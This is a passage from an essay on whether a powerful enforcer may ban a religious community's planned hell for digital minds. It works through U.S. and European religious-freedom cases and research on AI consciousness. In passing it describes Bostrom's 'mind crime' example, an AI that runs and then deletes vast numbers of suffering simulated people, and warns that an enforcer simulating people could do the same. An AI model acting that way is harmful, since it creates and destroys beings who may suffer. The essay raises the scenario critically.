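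Parts of this reasoning are weak. Judge Kovler, who agreed with the result, regretted that his colleagues had rejected plural legal systems without analysing them, although modern constitutional law lets members of minorities have more than one personal status under certain conditions. The judges objected to sharia particularly because of its criminal law, yet they described Refah's policy as applying some of sharia's private-law rules. They also repeated that a neutral state may not assess the legitimacy of religious beliefs, but then declared that pluralism has no place in sharia, which is a contested judgment about a religion. *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, a commentary from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), raises due process concerns because, a week before dissolving the party, the Turkish court struck down a rule that let it treat a party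 as a centre of unconstitutional activity only if members had criminal convictions.

An enforcer could not adopt the whole European ruling, because it polices a plurality of legal systems. Erbakan's proposal resembles Alexander's archipelago with everyone living on one island. The ruling's argument about timing is more useful. The judges let Turkey act early because a party that governed alone would have been free to carry out its plans. Harrow already governs itself, so by that reasoning the enforcer could dissolve it the day it adopted provision 9. But the enforcer is far stronger than Harrow and could stop a hell at any later point, so the main reason for haste does not apply. The other reason is the speed of the machines, which matters only if Harrow has the equipment. The enforcer can therefore leave provisions 9 and 10 in Harrow's law book and act as soon as the community starts to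 assemble what it would need to carry them out.

### Trials, registers and ordinary penalties

The tribunal and the expulsion from worship stay within what Locke allowed every church. A congregation that could not decide who had broken its rules, or whom to pray with, would hardly govern itself. The enforcer has to check only that a member expelled from worship loses nothing else. Some of Harrow's digital members may run on machines that the community owns, and a member who was removed from the machine as well as from worship might stop existing.

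The register of verdicts is speech, but it could harm the people it names, because other communities might refuse them work or entry. Harrow may say what it thinks of its own members, but it has a much weaker claim to publish verdicts on outsiders or former members. Reasonable rules would require the register to state that a religious tribunal made the finding, to record appeals, and to remove the names of people who leave. These rules would not restrict what the elders may believe about the guilty.

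Fines and confinement are force, which Locke left to the state. Harrow is a state as well as a church, so the enforcer can allow these penalties and regulate them, mostly through caps, which are discussed later under community courts. The confinement clause sets a term of "30 days" without specifying whose clock applies. If Harrow ran a digital prisoner at a thousand times human speed, he would experience about 82 years in his cell. If it paused him instead, he would experience no confinement but miss a month of the outside world. The enforcer should require the code to count time as the prisoner experiences it, and to limit separately how much of the outside world he may miss.

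### Copies and new minds

The hell that holds copies of the condemned is clearly infliction if the copies can suffer. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also hold that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. Some philosophers disagree because they regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon. Harrow can hardly take that position, because it builds this hell expecting the copies to suffer, and a punishment that nobody felt would not give the wicked what they supposedly deserve. The elders could be wrong, so their expectation does not prove that the copies are persons, but it does stop them from defending provision 9 on the ground that the copies are only property.

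Harrow might argue instead that the copy is the sinner himself, with the same memories and the same guilt. Bostrom and Shulman give this some support. The law holds people responsible for what they did years earlier, and several closely related instances of one mind might likewise share responsibilities. The argument doesn't help Harrow much, though. If the copy is the sinner, then he has the same claim against torture as the sinner had before anyone copied him. If the copy is somebody else, Harrow is torturing an innocent man. (Whether the original could agree to it beforehand is a question about consent, which needs its own treatment.)

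Copying also multiplies the punishment. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, proposes duties towards AI systems that increase with the evidence of consciousness, and treats each running instance as a separate subject. On that view, imprisoning a thousand copies of one murderer punishes a thousand subjects, even if Harrow's tribunal has passed only one sentence.

The new minds in provision 10 are a strange case even for a retributivist, because a mind condemned from its first moment has done nothing wrong. To justify condemning them, Harrow would need a doctrine of inherited guilt or predestination, and serious theologies have contained both. The enforcer doesn't need to refute these doctrines, because it would forbid the torment whether or not the victims deserved it.

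Harrow's elders would also be unusually responsible for what happened to such minds. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, points out that software developers have more control over their creations than parents have over their children, since developers design both the beings and their world. Bostrom and Shulman advise against creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created, as minds designed to accept the fire might.

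### Imagining a punishment in too much detail

The scripted hell is a depiction only if its figures feel nothing. People have shown the torments of the damned in paintings, sermons and plays for centuries without hurting the sinners they portrayed. Bostrom and Shulman accept that digital actors who are faring well may play characters in pain, and that systems which imitate suffering without any capacity for it may be acceptable substitutes. They mention that someone could still object to the appearance of deliberate torment for reasons of dignity or symbolism. An enforcer should not act on that objection, because it would also condemn a fresco of the Last Judgment.

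They also warn about method acting. A digital actor preparing to play a damned soul might model the character in such detail that the model suffered, even while the actor felt comfortable. Nick Bostrom had already named this kind of wrong "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). His example was an AI that runs enormous numbers of detailed simulated people to study human psychology, then destroys them when they are no longer informative.

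Humans probably don't create a victim when they imagine a punishment. Denis the Carthusian's readers could picture a naked man in a glowing stove, but the man they pictured had no nerves, memories or wishes of his own. A digital believer with far greater mental capacity might picture the man in enough detail to create a real person. For such a believer, contemplating the punishment would inflict it, and the belief–practice distinction would fail for pure thought, where American judges thought it most secure. The judges in *Cantwell* called the freedom to believe absolute, which makes sense only if thinking has no victims.

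Bostrom and Shulman conclude that freedom of thought, like freedom of speech and of reproduction, needs adapting for AIs with superhuman capabilities. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires. They say protective rules may have to cover harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought. For Harrow's digital members the adaptation can be small. Believing that the wicked deserve endless fire, arguing for it, praying for it or taking comfort in it creates no sufferer, so the digital believer loses only the freedom to run a mind that experiences the burning. Locke's rule about infant sacrifice supports the same limit, because it would apply in a private mind as it does in a private house. How anyone could inspect private computation without also policing belief is a separate problem.

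The enforcer has to obey this rule too. A superintelligent enforcer might simulate the elders and their prisoners in detail to predict whether the elders would ever start their hell. It would then create the victims it was trying to protect.

### How to tell whether the figures feel anything

Harrow declares that its 1,000 scripted figures feel nothing, but the enforcer cannot check this by watching them. The script makes them scream, and a better script would make them more convincing. Mikeda calls this the gaming problem. She judges that Replika, a companion app, produces convincing empathy, but she finds no credible evidence in its architecture that it feels anything. The enforcer could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real feeling as scripted. Gualeni quotes Bostrom's 2003 remark that it is not obvious whether anything could behave exactly like a human and yet lack conscious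 experience. If Bostrom's doubt is justified, Harrow has less reason to trust its own declaration the more lifelike it makes the figures.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify such doubts in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They combined 13 views of consciousness and 206 indicators, such as whether a system keeps a model of itself, with experts' ratings of several systems. Starting each system at a one-in-six probability of being conscious, they estimated 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 8% for the language models of 2024, about 50% for chickens and 85% for humans.

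Shiller and colleagues warn against reading these figures as real probabilities, because the results depend heavily on the starting value. They give the evidence about the 2024 models a likelihood ratio of 0.43, meaning that it is a bit less than half as probable if the models are conscious as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, this would lower a starting probability of 50% to about 30%, and one of 2% to less than 1%. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a ratio calibrated on humans does not automatically transfer to systems with a very different body and organisation. An enforcer should therefore be careful with fixed thresholds. Mikeda cites a proposal that a probability of about one in a thousand is enough for moral consideration when the possible harm is severe, but applying that threshold mechanically to the model's output would protect ELIZA.

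McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, offers a more workable test for the scripted hell. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to say how likely a machine is to be conscious, but he thinks it much easier to find out whether a machine has valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad if the machine were conscious. He compares this to colour vision in sharks, which have only one type of cone cell and cannot tell colours apart. We therefore know that sharks don't experience colour, even if we don't know whether they experience anything. Similarly, a figure with no states that would feel bad cannot be in pain, whether or not it is conscious.

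One objection is that an unconscious feeling may be a contradiction. McClelland cites evidence of unconscious emotions that guide behaviour, but he doesn't need it, because the test only requires states that *would* feel bad if they were conscious. He admits that the new question has its own uncertainties, though ordinary ones that research can reduce. Others are more hopeful about the old question of consciousness itself. *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, a survey of the field, starts from the premise that methods from cognitive science can already narrow the range of plausible answers.

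For Harrow, the test means examining how the figures work. If they are only animations that play back recorded screams, nothing in them could feel pain. But Bostrom and Shulman describe how an agent trained by reward and punishment, given a virtual body with damage sensors tied to negative reward, would protect an injured limb, look for virtual painkillers and plan ahead to avoid harm. Scientists use these behaviours to identify pain in animals. If Harrow built its figures this way, the enforcer should not accept that they are "scripted". Figures played by a language model fall somewhere in between. Mikeda finds no valenced states in basic language models while they are producing text, but her judgment covers current systems, and each new design would need a new assessment.

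### A thousand figures at five per cent

Inspection may leave some doubt about whether the figures suffer. Suppose the enforcer finds a mechanism in them that might amount to pain, and estimates that each of the 1,000 has a 5% chance of being a conscious sufferer. The expected number of sufferers is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) multiplies such a number by the degree of suffering to get a total risk, which in a hell would be very large. But two quite different situations can have the same expected number of sufferers.

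Harrow's 1,000 burning figures could each have a 5% chance of suffering for two different reasons. The doubt may be separate for each figure. Perhaps Harrow bought them from a dealer who admits that one in twenty, chosen at random, contains a copied person. Then about 50 people are almost certainly burning. Or the doubt may be common to all the figures, because they run the same program and nobody knows whether that program can feel. Then there is a 95% chance that nobody suffers and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

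| | Separate doubts | One shared doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sufferers | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that nobody suffers | practically zero | 95% |
| Likely number of sufferers | about 36 to 64 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Sufferers after extra weight on the worst outcomes | about 54 | 97.5 |

The last row uses a method from the philosopher Lara Buchak, which Clatterbuck applies to farmed shrimp in *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*. Clatterbuck assumes a 10% chance that shrimp are sentient and that either all of them are or none are. The method starts from the worst outcome and squares the probability of getting anything better. With one shared doubt, the 95% chance that nobody suffers counts as 0.95², or about 90%, so the enforcer acts as if it faced 97.5 sufferers. With separate doubts, an outcome much worse than 50 sufferers is very unlikely, so the weighting hardly changes the result.

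Clatterbuck describes other attitudes to risk that would incline the enforcer the opposite way. Somebody who hates wasted effort would dislike a ban that had a 95% chance of helping no one. Somebody who distrusts uncertain probabilities would rather help beings who certainly suffer, or pay for more research. Research is particularly worthwhile when the doubt is shared, because one discovery about the program would settle the matter for all 1,000 figures. When the doubts are separate, the enforcer has to examine each figure.

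The scripted hell is probably closer to the shared case. Shiller and colleagues found that different views of consciousness lead to widely different conclusions about the same system, but whichever view is right will apply equally to every figure that runs the same program. The two kinds of doubt can also combine. If there is a 10% chance that figures of this general type can suffer, and half of them would if they could, each figure still has a 5% chance of suffering. The enforcer would then face a 10% chance of roughly 500 sufferers.

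These differences affect what a precautionary rule should measure. A rule that limited expected suffering would treat separate and shared doubts alike. A rule that applied whenever somebody was more likely than not to be suffering would give odd results. If the doubt about each figure were separate, the rule would allow 13 figures and forbid 14, because the chance that none is suffering (0.95 for each figure) first falls below one half at 14. Harrow could then escape the rule by running several small hells. If a single doubt covered all the figures, the rule would never apply, even to a billion of them, because the chance that anyone was suffering would stay at 5%.

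The enforcer would do better to apply its rule to each figure separately. A figure that may be in pain has the same claim to protection whether it burns alone or with 999 others. Under this approach both cases get the same answer, and Harrow gains nothing by dividing up its hell. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats even a 2% chance that AI systems will soon matter morally as too large to neglect, and 5% is above that.

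A sceptic can reply that 5% is itself a guess, and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that nobody can match precautions to a risk without some estimate of how likely consciousness is. This objection is serious where precautions are very disruptive, for example if the enforcer had to shut down a hospital's computers. In the scripted hell, Harrow can replace the doubtful mechanism with animations or well-off digital actors, and the congregation can still see the same fire and hear the same sermon. There may be a 95% chance that this change protects nobody, but the believers lose almost nothing by it. If Harrow refused because it wanted figures that really dread the fire, it would be giving up its claim that they feel nothing, and the enforcer would have to treat the scripted hell like the one that holds the copies.

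## Writing a ban that applies to everyone

After sorting Harrow's code, the enforcer knows it has to stop the hell that holds copies of the condemned and the hell that the elders would fill with new minds, but it still has to word the rule. A ban on hells would be a bad rule, because it would cover only communities that think about punishment in religious terms. A secular prison could still run its inmates at a thousand times human speed, and a games company could still torment digital persons for its customers. Harrow's members could then fairly say that the enforcer objected to their faith more than to the pain.

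American judges test whether a law is neutral and generally applicable, meaning that it does not target religion and does not excuse comparable secular conduct. The U.S. Constitution does not bind the enforcer, but the cases show how easily officials who talk about preventing harm can end up punishing a religion.

### The peyote case

Alfred Smith and Galen Black worked for a private drug rehabilitation organisation in Oregon. It fired them because they had taken peyote, a cactus that contains the hallucinogen mescaline, as a sacrament at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused them unemployment benefits, saying they had lost their jobs through misconduct. Possessing peyote was a felony there. The state's drug law made no exception for worship, but Oregon's highest court held that the Constitution required one.

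In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court that believers must obey a neutral law that applies to everyone, even if it forbids something their religion requires. He compared Oregon's drug law to a general tax, which does not abridge the freedom of the press merely because publishers have to pay it. He relied on *Reynolds* and repeated Waite's warning about letting every citizen become a law unto himself.

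Smith and Black asked the Court to apply the older test of strict scrutiny. Scalia replied that the Court had never used it to strike down anything except refusals of unemployment benefits. In those cases, officials already decided, person by person, whether someone had "good cause" to be out of work. Officials who weigh individual excuses may not reject religious ones without a compelling reason. Oregon's drug law gave no one that discretion, so the older test did not apply.

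Scalia also thought the older test unworkable for ordinary laws. Judges could not reserve it for practices central to a religion, because no judge can tell a believer what is central to his faith. Without that limit, throwing rice at a church wedding would get the same protection as marrying in church. He wrote that a society applying the test to every law would be courting anarchy, and that the danger "increases in direct proportion to the society's diversity of religious beliefs". This argument is stronger for the enforcer than it was for the United States, because people start communities like Harrow in order to live differently from everyone else. Few common rules would last if each community's deepest conviction could suspend them.

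The opinion still leaves a good deal beyond a government's reach. Under *Smith*, a government may not:

- compel anyone to affirm a religious belief;
- punish people for expressing religious doctrines that it thinks false;
- impose special disabilities on people because of their religious views or status;
- take sides in a dispute over religious authority or dogma;
- forbid an act only when people do it for religious reasons.

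Scalia noted that no earlier case had involved the last point, but he thought it would doubtless be unconstitutional to ban bowing down before a golden calf. These limits protect more than Harrow's creed and its teaching. The enforcer may not bar people who hold the doctrine from founding communities or owning computers. If Harrow's elders disagree over whether their scriptures command them to build a hell, the enforcer must stay out of the dispute. It may not forbid Harrow to stage a fire with unfeeling figures if it lets a theatre do the same.

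Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Oregon should win but rejected Scalia's reasoning. She wrote that a law barring someone from an act of worship prohibits the free exercise of his religion, even if it bars everyone else too. This is hard to deny. Requiring a law to apply to everyone protects believers from malice but much less from indifference, since most people don't mind a ban on something they never do. Scalia conceded that small religions would be at a disadvantage but called this an unavoidable consequence of democratic government. He pointed out that several states had voluntarily exempted sacramental peyote.

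The enforcer cannot give that answer, because nobody elects it and Harrow has no legislature in which to bargain for an exemption. So the enforcer should treat generality as the minimum requirement for a ban, and still hear communities that say the ban has caught an innocent practice.

### The ban on animal sacrifice

Hialeah, Florida, failed even this lenient test. In 1987 the Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye leased land there for a house of worship. Its members practise Santeria, a religion that enslaved Yoruba people developed in Cuba. Santeria teaches that spirits called orishas need sacrifices to survive, and its priests kill chickens, goats and other animals by cutting the arteries in the neck. The city council held an emergency session within weeks after the church announced its plans. By late September it had passed four ordinances, with penalties of up to $500 and 60 days in jail.

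Two of the ordinances defined sacrifice as to "unnecessarily kill, torment, torture, or mutilate an animal" in a ritual or ceremony, when food was not the main purpose. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), Justice Anthony Kennedy showed that the council had left nearly every other way of killing an animal legal, although the definition reads like a rule against cruelty. People in Hialeah could fish, poison rats, put down unwanted pets and slaughter small numbers of pigs or cattle for sale. Florida law let them hunt with live animals and inflict pain on animals "in the interest of medical science". The definition also excluded kosher slaughter. In practice, the ordinances applied to almost nobody except Santeria worshippers, and all nine justices voted to strike them down.

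Kennedy found that the ordinances were not neutral, because their object was to suppress a religion, and not generally applicable, because the city pursued its aims only against religious conduct. A law with either fault must pass strict scrutiny, which such laws rarely do.

In the opinion, Kennedy treated the words "sacrifice" and "ritual" as evidence of targeting but not as proof, since both also have secular uses. Using the word "hell" in a ban on torment would raise the same suspicion. Secular wording alone would not be enough, because judges also look at what a law does in practice.

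The word "unnecessarily" caused more trouble. The first ordinance copied Florida's cruelty law, which punished anyone who unnecessarily killed any animal. The city called the ordinance the epitome of a neutral prohibition, but officials had to decide which killings were necessary. They counted hunting and pest control as necessary but not worship, and so ranked religious reasons below secular ones. A ban on "unnecessary suffering" would lead enforcers to make the same mistake. Most officials would find a prison governor's reasons practical and a Harrow elder's mad, though their prisoners might feel the same pain.

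Kennedy explained that the city could have regulated a method of killing for everyone if it disliked the method, or passed a rule on waste disposal if it worried about carcasses in public places. The enforcer should likewise write its rule about pain, without mentioning the rite.

He also cited the emergency session, where the crowd jeered the church's priest, the police chaplain called Santeria the worship of demons, and the council president asked what they could do to stop the church from opening. Only Justice John Paul Stevens joined this part of the opinion, so it carries less authority. The timing is still instructive, because the city claimed that sacrifices had long caused problems but did nothing about them until the church arrived. The enforcer would do well to enact its ban before any community asks for a hell. If it waited until Harrow's elders had voted for provision 9, they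 would reasonably ask why nobody had worried about the games company.

A ban need not burden all communities equally. Kennedy accepted that a law may fall mainly on one religion if the harm it addresses is a legitimate concern for reasons other than hostility to that religion, and gave *Reynolds* as an example. If Harrow were the only place where anyone wanted to torment digital persons, a general ban would still be neutral.

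### How one exception can undo a general law

Hialeah had made so many exceptions that Kennedy did not have to say how many a law may have. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court became much stricter. California had limited gatherings in private homes during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people who met at home for worship challenged the limits. In *Tandon v. Newsom*, the Court ruled that a law is not generally applicable "whenever" it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. A state cannot defend such a law by showing that it treats some other secular activities as badly as religious exercise.

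The outcome then depends on which activities are comparable. The Free Speech Center's *Tandon v. Newsom* reports that five of the nine justices compared the risks that activities pose and disregarded people's reasons for taking part. California lost because it let people visit shops and hairdressers without showing that the virus was less likely to spread there than at a prayer meeting. The epidemiological comparison was debatable, but the principle suits the enforcer, who can compare the pain in Harrow's hell with the pain in a prison or a game without deciding whether piety is a better motive than profit.

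A few months later Philadelphia lost because of an exception that it had never granted. The city had stopped referring foster children to Catholic Social Services, which would not work with same-sex couples. The Congressional Research Service's *Fulton v. Philadelphia* (2021) recounts that the city's contract forbade agencies to reject families because of sexual orientation unless a commissioner granted an exception in his or her "sole discretion". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this power, even unused, kept the rule from being generally applicable, because it invited officials to decide which reasons for breaking the rule deserved sympathy.

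In *COVID-19 Church-Closure Cases and the Free Exercise of Religion*, Storslee distinguishes laws that treat some secular activities, called comparators, better than religion from laws that require officials to weigh religious reasons before deciding whether to regulate. A drafter has to avoid both problems. A ban on torment with an exception for prisons would fail because it treats prisons better than religion, and a ban that the enforcer could waive "where appropriate" would fail even if the enforcer never granted a waiver.

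Rothschild (2025) describes the Court's approach as a new rule of religious equality and proposes an alternative. Under this rule, a government that exempts a secular activity from a general law must also exempt all comparable religious activity. Applied mechanically, the rule could defeat almost any law, because almost every law has limits that look like exceptions. *Free Exercise's Lingering Ambiguity* describes a state regulation that required pharmacies to dispense contraceptives but excused them if, for instance, a medicine was out of stock. A trial judge concluded that the state must therefore excuse pharmacists who objected on religious grounds to Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. The appeal judges disagreed because they saw no evidence that the regulators had pursued their aims only against religious conduct.

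The customer goes home without the pill whether the pharmacist objects to selling it or has run out, so a strict comparison of harms favours the trial judge. But only the objector could have supplied it. The enforcer will face the same issue when a faulty machine causes a digital person pain that nobody could have prevented. It has to excuse the operator, and it should do this by forbidding only what people do knowingly. Accidents then fall outside the ban for everybody, including Harrow, and nobody needs an exception. This is partly a trick of drafting, since lawyers can restate most exceptions as definitions, but it is fair here because the limit doesn't depend on whose reasons the enforcer finds persuasive.

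### The case now before the Supreme Court

Lower courts disagree about how much an exception matters, and the Supreme Court took up the question in 2026. Colorado pays for children to attend public or private preschools their parents choose. Participating preschools must give families an equal opportunity to enrol regardless of characteristics including religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Two Catholic parishes and the Archdiocese of Denver asked for an exemption to admit only families who support Catholic beliefs, including those on sex and gender. Colorado refused, and a federal appeals court ruled for the state.

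The preschools argue that Colorado already makes exceptions to its equal-opportunity rule. Their U.S. Supreme Court petition in *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy* (2026) lists preschools that may admit only children of colour, children from low-income families or children with disabilities. Colorado denies that these are exceptions. Elwood's *“Universal” pre-K causes court to re-re-reconsider major religious precedent* reports that the state describes them as targeted protection for the groups the rule is meant to help. Elwood adds that the preschools count a 7–4 split among the appeals courts over which exceptions stop a law from counting as general.

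On 20 April 2026 the Court agreed to decide two of the preschools' three questions. One is whether a challenger must show that officials have unfettered discretion or that the law exempts identical secular conduct. The other, which matters less for a criminal ban, concerns programmes that exclude religious institutions from public benefits without saying so openly. The Court declined to consider the third, whether to overrule *Smith*. *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts only three justices ready to do that. It suggests that Justice Brett Kavanaugh sees no need to, now that *Tandon* gives believers so much protection.

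The justices heard the case on 3 November. The Free Speech Center's *Supreme Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether a school could reject a child simply because the parents are a same-sex couple. The archdiocese's lawyer replied that it could if this was sincere religious exercise. Helen Norton, for Colorado, said religious preschools remained free to teach their beliefs about sex and marriage. Kavanaugh asked why the state had provoked a clash of rights when every family could find a suitable school. CBS News' headline was *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic preschools* (2026). The Court had not announced a decision by early December 2026.

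The result could affect many laws. *St. Mary's Catholic Parish v. Roy*, from the US National Association of Counties (NACo), warns that a broad ruling would expose tax rules with hardship exemptions and anti-discrimination rules that spare small businesses to legal challenge. Counties have a stake in the outcome, but the examples are realistic. The enforcer can avoid most of this uncertainty because it writes few rules and can write them from scratch. If its ban on torment has no exceptions and gives no one the power to grant any, the ban will count as general whichever side wins the Colorado case.

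### When the victims are not human

In all the American cases except Hialeah's, the state was protecting humans. The European Court of Human Rights has gone further towards protecting non-humans, in *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024). Belgian law had long required slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them but exempted religious slaughter. Flanders and Wallonia, two of Belgium's three regions, ended the exemption and let believers use reversible, non-lethal stunning instead. Muslims and Jews who hold that the animal must not be stunned complained that the change violated their freedom of religion.

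The judges unanimously found no violation. Article 9 does not mention animals, so they treated animal welfare as a matter of "public morals". They gave weight to the scientific evidence that stunning reduces suffering, the regional parliaments' search for a compromise, and believers' continued ability to obtain meat from elsewhere. The ruling therefore allowed restrictions on a religious rite to protect animals, which have no legal personality and cannot complain to a court.

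However, "public morals" is a poor basis for protecting digital persons. It protects animals because people care about them, and a public that grew used to screaming machines might stop caring. At least for minds that the enforcer has good reason to treat as persons, it should rely instead on the article's protection for the rights of others, which is based on the victim's own rights.

The believers also objected that hunters and anglers may kill animals without stunning them. The judges answered that killing wild animals differs from slaughtering farmed ones. In 2020 the European Union's Court of Justice had reasoned, in its ruling on the Flemish decree, that hunting would lose its meaning if hunters had to stun the animal first. American judges who followed *Tandon* would probably find that reasoning unconvincing. If the aim is to spare animals pain when they die, a badly shot deer is comparable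 to a sheep with its throat cut. The European reasoning would also be dangerous for the enforcer, because a company that sold games with real victims could argue that the games would be meaningless without the victims.

Still, the regions made their law more general in a good way, by abolishing an exception and regulating the method, as Kennedy had advised Hialeah to do. Justice Samuel Alito suggested in *Fulton* that a government might escape strict scrutiny by removing its exceptions, and the enforcer can do this whenever it finds that one of its rules exempts somebody.

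### A check for unequal exceptions

These cases suggest a check for any draft ban. The enforcer should first write down the harm it wants to prevent, without mentioning anyone's motive. It should then list the secular conduct that causes the same harm and ask whether the draft holds each kind to the same rule. If the draft spares any of this conduct, the enforcer must either bring it under the rule or show that it causes less harm. The enforcer may not defend the exemption, as Hialeah did, by saying that the conduct has a better purpose.

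Here is a draft that fails:

> No community may operate a hell or any other place of ritual torment for digital persons. This rule does not apply to prisons, licensed research or entertainment. The enforcer may allow further exceptions where it finds them necessary.

And here is one that passes:

> 1. Nobody may knowingly cause a person, human or digital, severe suffering for any reason, or knowingly take a serious risk of doing so.
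> 2. Suffering is severe if it exceeds the limits in the schedule, which count time as the sufferer experiences it.
> 3. This rule binds every individual, company and community, and the enforcer.
> 4. Nobody may grant exceptions.

| Conduct that could cause severe suffering | Under the failing draft | Under the passing draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow's hell for copies of the condemned | Forbidden | Forbidden |
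| A secular prison that runs inmates at high speed | Exempt | Forbidden beyond the limits |
| A laboratory that simulates burn victims | Exempt with a licence | Forbidden beyond the limits |
| A game whose characters really feel pain | Exempt | Forbidden beyond the limits |
| The enforcer's own punishments and predictive simulations | Not covered | Forbidden beyond the limits |

The passing draft mentions no religion, not even in a list of forbidden purposes, because "for any reason" already covers worship. It uses "knowingly" instead of words such as "cruelly", which would let a jailer argue that he was serving God and bore no malice. The draft also covers humans, because a ban that protected only digital persons would let a neighbouring community torture its human prisoners, and Harrow's elders could ask why their own prisoners mattered more.

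The schedule is necessary because nearly every punishment causes some suffering, and a ban on all of it would abolish ordinary confinement. An inspector has to measure how much a prisoner suffers and for how long, but does not need to know why anyone is inflicting the punishment. This differs from the case-by-case judgment that kept the rule in Philadelphia's contract from being generally applicable. The limits should be in force before a dispute arises, so that the enforcer cannot adjust them to target a community it dislikes.

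Medicine seems to need an exception, since an engineer may have to cause pain to repair a damaged mind. Usually the engineer could pause the mind or switch off its pain first, much as the Belgian regions required slaughterhouses to stun animals. Some repairs may need the patient awake, and an exception for those would have to rest on the patient's consent. Dangerous sports and penance also raise the question of whether consent can justify pain, so the ban needs a general rule on consent.

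The laboratory is the hardest case. Suppose its researchers torment a hundred simulated burn victims to develop a painkiller that will help a million digital persons. If the enforcer defines its aim as reducing total suffering, it could exempt the laboratory and still ban the hell, because only the laboratory serves that aim. But Harrow's elders could reply that the fear of their hell prevents crimes. The enforcer would then have to judge whether that was true, and let them build the hell if it was.

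The American test has this weakness because judges compare activities in light of the government's aim, and a government can often describe its aim so that the activities it favours are no longer comparable. The enforcer can limit the problem by defining its aim as protecting each person from severe suffering at another's hands. The laboratory then falls under the ban. Researchers could still study milder pain within the limits, or use models that feel nothing, but medicine may progress more slowly and some patients might suffer longer. The enforcer should accept that harm openly instead of hiding it in a licensing scheme.

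The enforcer's own punishments are the easiest to overlook. If Harrow's engineers started their machine, the enforcer would have to stop them and might have to confine them. It might be tempted to threaten something worse, because the crime is so terrible and the threat might deter others, but the passing draft would forbid this. An enforcer that tormented torturers because they deserved it would be practising Harrow's doctrine while banning everyone else from doing so.

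## Hearing a claim for a religious exemption

The enforcer will have to hear claims for religious exemptions even though nobody may grant exceptions to the ban on severe suffering. It will have other rules, about registers, confinement and the running of machines, and some of them will obstruct religious practices that hurt nobody. Harrow's elders will also protest that the ban itself makes them disobey God, and the enforcer owes them a hearing, if only to explain where their argument fails.

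American federal law has a well-developed procedure for such hearings. After the peyote case, Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) in 1993 to bring back strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that Congress could not impose the Act on the states, so it now binds only the federal government. In 2000 Congress passed a narrower law that applies the same test to prisoners' claims and disputes over religious buildings.

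The claimant has to prove that he sincerely holds a religious belief and that the government substantially burdens his practice of it. To satisfy strict scrutiny, the government then has to prove that the burden serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it. Judges may ask whether a claimant believes what he professes, but not whether the belief is true. The Supreme Court settled this in *United States v. Ballard* (1944), in which prosecutors had accused the leaders of a religious movement of collecting money by falsely claiming to heal the sick. Most governments don't dispute sincerity, so the argument usually begins with whether the burden is substantial.

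### Four claimants who won

Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist, worked in a textile mill in South Carolina. The mill switched to a six-day week in 1959 and dismissed her because she would not work on Saturday, her Sabbath. She tried three other mills without success, and the state then denied her unemployment benefits because she had turned down suitable work. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), U.S. Supreme Court Justice William Brennan compared the denial to a fine for worshipping on Saturday, since it made her choose between her faith and her income. The state feared that people would falsely claim to keep the Sabbath. Brennan found no evidence of this, and added that even with such evidence, the state would have had to show that no other rule could stop them.

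A Wisconsin county court fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. The law required attendance until 16, but the fathers believed that high school would endanger their own salvation and their children's. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) that only "interests of the highest order" could outweigh a religious claim. He accepted that education was important but asked what another year or two of school would achieve for these children, whom the Amish were already training for farm and household work. Wisconsin argued that children who later left the community would be unprepared for life outside it, but Burger called this speculative.

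*Yoder* is still important. Justice Scalia treated it as a different kind of case from the peyote case because it also involved parents' rights over their children's education. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court relied on it when it sided with Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters.

The third claimant was a small American branch of a Brazilian church, O Centro Espírita Beneficente União do Vegetal. Its members take communion by drinking hoasca, a tea that contains the hallucinogen DMT, and customs officers had seized a shipment of it. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the government conceded that the members were sincere and that the drug law burdened their worship. It argued that the tea endangered their health, that some of it might reach recreational users, and that the drug law would not work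 with exceptions. The trial judge had found the evidence on the first two points evenly balanced. Because the government had to prove its case, that was enough for the church to win at this early stage.

Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the argument that an exception for one person would require exceptions for everybody, which he mocked as the perennial answer of bureaucrats. Under RFRA, he wrote, the government must show the harm of exempting the particular claimant, and a general interest in enforcing the law is not enough. Congress had allowed members of Native American churches to use peyote for decades without undermining the drug laws.

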